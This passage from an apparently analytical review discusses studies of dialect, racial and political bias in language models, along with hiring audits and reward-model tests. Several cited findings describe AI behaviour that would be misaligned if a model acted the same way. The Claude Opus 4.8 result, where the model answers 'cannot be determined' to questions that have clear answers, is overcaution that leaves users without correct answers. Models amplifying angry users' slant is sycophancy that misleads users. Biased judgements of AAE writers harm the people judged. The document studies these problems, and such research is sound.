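These results support the claim that ordinary preference tuning does little to change covert associations, but they only partly reproduce what Hofmann and colleagues described. Base Llama 3 linked both very good and very bad traits to AAE and neutral ones to SAE, so the pattern that remained after tuning wasn't uniformly negative. The top five traits overtly associated with African Americans remained negative on average in all the models compared, whereas GPT-3.5's were positive.

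The tuning was also light. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Meta's own tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, went through far more training, and its covert pattern did change. On matched texts, its associations differed least between good and bad traits, though it associated nearly all of them more with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues regard this as a new bias replacing the old one, but a shift that applies equally to "brilliant" and "lazy" is hard to call a stereotype. The result suggests that heavier tuning can alter covert associations.

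### Race or colour?

The most dramatic evidence against tuning comes from word associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how much it agreed with statements such as one relating black to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they gave the model the words and asked it to pair them. An unbiased model should score near 0% on the explicit prompts by rejecting the statements, and should pair "black" with the negative words about half the time on the implicit ones.

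Tuning reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The base model already leaned in the same direction, so tuning may have turned a slight preference into a nearly fixed answer, as it did with arbitrary choices in OLMo 3.

When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's implicit bias was 38.5%, below the 50% that would indicate no bias. The tuned model evidently doesn't link Black people to guilt and weapons whenever a question is indirect. Names also hint at race without stating it, so the difference between overt and covert cues can't fully explain these results.

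Sun and colleagues propose "race blindness" as the explanation. On their account, a tuned model activates the safeguards it learned in tuning when it recognizes that a question is about race. If it interprets "black" and "white" as colours, the safeguards stay off and the old association determines the answer.

They used activation patching to look for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed "black" or "white" in an association prompt, then inserted that activity into a new prompt, which asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour. A positive score meant a shift towards "colour", and a negative score meant a shift towards "race". The tuned model scored 0.188, while the base model scored −0.022, close to even. For comparison, the tuned model scored 0.189 when the association prompt was plainly about colours and −0.345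 when it used racial names.

To test whether the missing idea of race caused the bias, Sun and colleagues took the model's internal activity for the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted it while the model processed the association prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the substitution worked best in early layers. They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, which reduced the bias to 42.4%.

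The substitution is the cleaner test, and it removed only about half of the excess over the unbiased 50%. The fine-tuning had a larger effect, but it taught the model more than the meaning of two words. One example answer described how employers treat Black and white workers unequally, so the model may have learned to look for discrimination. The 8B model is also poorly suited to testing an account of hidden bias, because very little of its bias was hidden before the fine-tuning, when its explicit bias was still 61.1%.

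The result may not be racial bias at all. If the tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours, it may be reproducing the old symbolism of darkness and light. The researchers' own check supports this reading, because the score was 93.6% when the prompt stated that the words were colours, almost the same as the original 91.4%. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever people could plausibly read it as racial, whatever its cause. That is a reasonable standard for judging a chatbot's output, since a reader who sees "black" paired with "guilty" can't tell which meaning the model used. But meeting that standard doesn't show that tuning strengthened a hidden belief about Black people, and the names result is evidence against that. Dialect is better evidence of covert racial bias because AAE can't be read as a colour.

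### Dialect and the reward

If preference tuning affects how models treat AAE, the reward is a likely cause. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the texts into African American Language, another name for AAE, with software and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

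In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when it was in African American English (AAE).

All 17 reward models also scored mainstream English above AAE in the translated texts, even when the user had written in AAE. The differences in overall scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But translation software can produce clumsy sentences, and the results were mixed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs based on human-written texts. Six reward models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine preferred AAE and two had no clear preference. The human-written texts had no request attached, unlike the responses a reward model normally scores, so neither test is conclusive.

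Finished models also tend towards standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), continuations in Standard American English (SAE) were more predictable than those in African American English (AAE) for all six models tested, even after a passage in AAE. When asked to choose a continuation for an AAE passage, Phi-4 picked SAE 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 picked AAE 63.4% of the time. The paper doesn't compare these models with their base versions, so the results can't be attributed to the reward.

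Preferring replies in SAE is also different from having a low opinion of people who speak AAE. Some AAE speakers may share the preference. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, because it means tuning may be less reliable at teaching a model to help people who write in AAE.

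### Newer dialect tests

Covert dialect bias persists in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues tested. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) used matched guise probing on ten open models, with prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives had an average association score of +0.154 with AAE, meaning they were on average about 17% more likely after AAE than after SAE. The score was much lower for tenants (+0.032) than for neighbours (+0.215) or roommates (+0.198).

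The effects are small. Abdullah and Orji ran the same test with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Scores for the dialects they studied, which included two Nigerian varieties, were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as scores for the trivial differences. The consistent direction of the effects is more persuasive than their size. All ten models linked AAE to negative adjectives in the roommate prompts, and nine did in the neighbour prompts.

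The bias against AAE may come partly from unfamiliarity. AAE text was much harder for the models to predict than SAE, with an average perplexity of 243 against 71. The models also associated negative adjectives with Nigerian Pidgin, which was hard to predict too, but not with Nigerian Standard English, which was easier to predict than SAE. Abdullah and Orji attribute the bias to pretraining. They tested both base and tuned models but left comparing them for later work, so the study can't show what tuning contributed.

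*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that fits worst with the masking account. Three tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini, rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated each tweet alone, SAE tweets scored 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations higher on "articulation", while the gap in "determination" was under 0.2. When they rated both versions of a tweet side by side, bias generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effects were on average about 52% larger.

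If tuning hides bias whenever the subject is obvious, labelling the tweets as AAE or SAE should have reduced it. In the side-by-side test, labels increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. They reduced it in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets one at a time, so the effect of a label depends on the task. Developers may also have trained their models to be careful only when a prompt names a race, and these labels named a dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two other tuned models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the instructions were in AAE.

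The traits with the largest gaps in Kondapally and colleagues' test were articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. A model could rate an informal tweet poorly on these because of its spelling and grammar, without inferring its author's race. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence of racial stereotypes than adjectives such as "lazy" or "aggressive" applied to the speaker. An AAE speaker is at the same disadvantage in either case when a model ranks their writing against someone else's.

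## How can models be biased against both minorities and conservatives?

The same model can argue for higher taxes on the wealthy, prefer job applicants with Black-sounding names, and describe people who write in African American English (AAE) as lazy. These results are compatible because they come from different tests. Researchers may ask a model for its opinions, for a decision about someone whose name suggests their race, or for a judgement of someone whose dialect suggests it.

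| | Cue | Task | Direction of bias | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | None, as the question is about policy | Answer a political question | Left on most questionnaires, but nearer the centre on Swiss referendums | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| Names | A name on a job application | Score the applicant or offer an interview | Mixed in GPT-3.5; in later models, towards Black names or absent | 2023 to 2026 |
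| Dialect | A text in AAE | Describe the writer, or choose a job, verdict or roommate | Mostly against AAE speakers | GPT-2 (2019) to recent open models |

Claims of bias against conservatives usually rest on the opinions models express, while claims of bias against minorities rest on how models treat people. A fair comparison also needs evidence of how models treat conservatives.

### How far left are the opinions?

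In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, giving arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would put Claude and Grok one answer apart.

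The *Post* had told the models to use no more than 30 words and write at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. A critic who repeated the test with the same instructions got similar results. But without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. Some questions also treated a fringe position, such as using the military to conquer new territory, as the right-wing one. When the critic dropped those questions as well, the share was 16% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude.

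But a model can mention both sides and still lean the same way every time. The critic had two other language models judge the overall leaning of the longer answers. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers as left of centre, most only mildly, compared with 16% of Claude's. The word limit seems to have greatly exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but it didn't create GPT-5.5's lean.

Another problem is that answering a political question isn't the same as making a political decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared the two on Swiss politics. He first gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left and least with those on the right.

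He then asked flagship models from nine companies to vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Gemini refused almost every question in the main version of the test, which left eight models. Each read a short official summary of a proposal and answered yes or no, and Barmettler compared the votes with the parties' recommendations. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more.

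Caution may explain part of the change. Left-wing parties in Switzerland back new proposals more often than other parties do, so a model that tends to vote no will look less left-wing. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But caution can't explain all of the change, because the other six models voted yes about half the time. The switch from a four-point scale to a yes-or-no vote may also have affected the results, although Barmettler argues that it could not have changed which parties ranked highest.

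The models may also have remembered how the votes turned out. GPT-5.4 matched the real result in 47 of 48 referendums. Barmettler replies that remembering results would not make a model agree with any particular party. That reply is weak if centrist parties usually back the winning side, as they tend to do. He also found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Command A, had only eight such votes each. The study gives good reason to doubt that a questionnaire predicts a model's decisions, but it is less convincing as evidence that the models are centrists.

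### Do models treat conservatives worse?

A conservative can disagree with a chatbot about taxes and still get good help from it. Worse treatment of conservatives would mean more refusals, weaker essays or more lecturing. Researchers test for this by giving a model matching requests from the left and the right and comparing the replies.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs, including requests for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A pair counted as even-handed if both replies engaged with the request in similar depth and with evidence of similar quality.

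| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also refused most often, but only 9% of the time. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Claude ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which call for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and GPT-5, as an alternative grader, agreed with it on 92% of the pairs it checked. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that avoided the request. Anthropic did not report which side got the worse replies, so even Llama's low score isn't evidence of bias against conservatives in particular.

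OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) does report a direction of bias. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, five for each topic, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Its models stayed close to neutral on calm prompts, but angry liberal prompts made their answers more biased than angry conservative ones did. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view. Since one common failure was to amplify the user's own slant, the models may have been readier to join in a liberal's outrage than a conservative's. This unequal treatment is favouritism towards liberals more than hostility to conservatives. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was, and it used one of its own models as the grader.

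*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, found much larger differences in tone. The researchers paired 50 left-coded and right-coded topics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. A judge model then looked for uneven framing, such as more caveats on one side. A score of 100% would mean no unevenness in any pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, but the same models scored 90% and 91% when the researchers ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests. Apparently a model can help both sides about equally often while writing about them in quite different tones.

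These scores don't show direction either. In the researchers' main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. A conservative Christian could reasonably object, but the likely reason is caution about a religious minority, which doesn't require any hostility to conservatives. Some of the unequal treatment that conservatives notice may therefore be a side effect of efforts to protect minorities.

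Huff and Lucas (2025), whom Phan and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence of bias against both a minority and the political right in a single task. Language models were more likely to classify a hypothetical incident as terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing.

### Names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the method to test 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer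 a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. This gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters had found among large American employers. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of pairs.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

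Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining data biased models against Black applicants, and that post-training first reversed this bias and later moved models towards neutrality. They infer this without having tested any base models. Newer models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in their pretraining data, size and design, and only one model represents 2023. Size or version may matter a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, which the same company released four months later, had a gap of only 0.16 points.

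The result for GPT-3.5-turbo is also evidence against the idea that preference tuning alone explains the reversal. OpenAI had already trained that model with human feedback, and it still favoured white names. If post-training explains the reversal, developers must have changed something about post-training after 2023.

Earlier audits add to the doubt. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men who had similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. A Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a similar white man's, and a Black woman's 1.7 points higher.

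Averaging over men and women nearly hides this pattern, since Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points lower than white ones. The audit also found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, whereas Gao and colleagues found GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The two teams used different applications and possibly different versions of the model, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a decision. If such details can reverse a gender gap, they might also reverse a racial gap of two points. Gao and colleagues also discuss an audit by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) that found no detectable bias by race or gender, though its résumés also differed in qualifications.

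Still, a reversal within one audit is harder to dismiss, because every model had the same applications and instructions. It also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that tuned Llama 3 70B did not pair Black-sounding names with negative words. But Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black names more than any other model in the hiring audit, rated tweets in AAE as less articulate when Kondapally and colleagues tested it.

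DeepSeek's models show all three patterns, but in different versions. DeepSeek-V3 rated AAE tweets lower, V3.1 favoured Black names by 1.04 points, and V4 Pro gave mostly left-leaning arguments in the *Post*'s test.

### Does tuning reward what raters can see?

One explanation is that preference tuning is responsible for both biases. Raters can see when an answer insults a named group or takes a harsh political position, so they mark it down. The model learns to avoid such answers, which moves its stated opinions to the left and improves what it says about named minorities. Raters don't notice when the model judges a writer's character by dialect, so tuning doesn't remove that bias.

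If this is right, base models should have little political lean and be overtly biased against minorities. Preference tuning should change both at about the same time and leave dialect bias much as it was. In the study by Hofmann and colleagues, only overt bias clearly fell between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fits this well.

Recent models also behave as if their developers had trained them to be careful about named groups. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that, on a standard test of questions about members of different groups, Claude's bias scores stayed close to zero, but its accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 88% to 72% across recent versions. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined.

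The OLMo 3 base model already leaned left before any tuning, which counts against the political half of the explanation. The hiring results fit only partly. A name is only a hint of race, and a rater who sees one rejected application can't tell whether the same applicant would have succeeded under another name. Tuning on visible faults should therefore leave a small racial gap in hiring decisions unchanged. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo fit this prediction, but those for the later models that favoured Black names do not.

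Supporters of the explanation could reply that models learn a general rule to treat Black people well, and apply it whenever they recognise a name as Black. They would then need to explain why models don't apply the same rule to AAE, which is also easy to recognise. Perhaps training examples about discrimination mention names far more often than dialects, which would fit Kondapally and colleagues' mixed results with labelled tweets. But on this version, the developers' choice of examples matters much more than what raters could see.

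Models can be biased even against groups that are named. Phan and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to choose between outcomes that affected different groups of people, and used its choices to estimate how much it valued their lives. Before they trained it further, it valued the lives of white people much more than those of any non-white group they tested. This is a problem for the explanation, which predicts that models behave well when race is explicit. Huff and Lucas's result about Muslims is a similar problem.

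### Do both biases come from pretraining?

The other explanation is that models learn both biases from the same text. A collection with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents can still teach a model a bias against AAE. For example, a newspaper article that supports a larger welfare state is usually in standard English, and a model trained on many such articles may learn both liberal positions and an association between standard English and competence. Left-leaning tuning examples then reinforce the political lean, but few examples deal with dialect, so tuning changes the dialect bias little.

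If this explanation is right, base models should have both biases. So far, the political lean has been found in OLMo 3's base model and the dialect bias in RoBERTa and T5. Ordinary preference tuning should also do little to dialect bias, as Barnhart and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B.

Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to Barmettler's German questionnaire. He takes this as evidence against pretraining as the source of the lean, presumably because the models' training texts should differ. But developers in both places collect much of the same public web, and a question in German may draw on much the same German text in every model. Companies may also train on each other's outputs, as The Decoder suggests in the case of Grok. If the pretraining texts overlap, we would expect similar answers, so the similarity can't rule out pretraining.

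Other results are harder to explain this way. Qwen 2.5's strong preference for China appeared only after post-training, and Llama 3 Instruct's dialect associations differed from its base model's. If base models favour white names, as Gao and colleagues assume, tuning must have reversed that bias, rather than just weakened it, in models that favour Black names.

The explanation can fit these results if we assume that tuning was stronger in those cases. But unless we specify in advance which biases tuning will strengthen, leave alone or reverse, the explanation is weak because it fits almost any outcome. It accounts for the origin of the political lean and the dialect bias better than the first explanation does. The hiring results seem to need something closer to the first, in which developers teach models to treat recognisable minorities well.

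The two kinds of bias may also be less separate inside a model than either explanation implies. To reduce political bias, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 political prompts, rewarding helpful answers and balanced framing. The training did not include choices between lives, yet afterwards the model's answers showed much less preference for the lives of some racial groups over others. Some of the political topics may have involved race, which would make the result less surprising.
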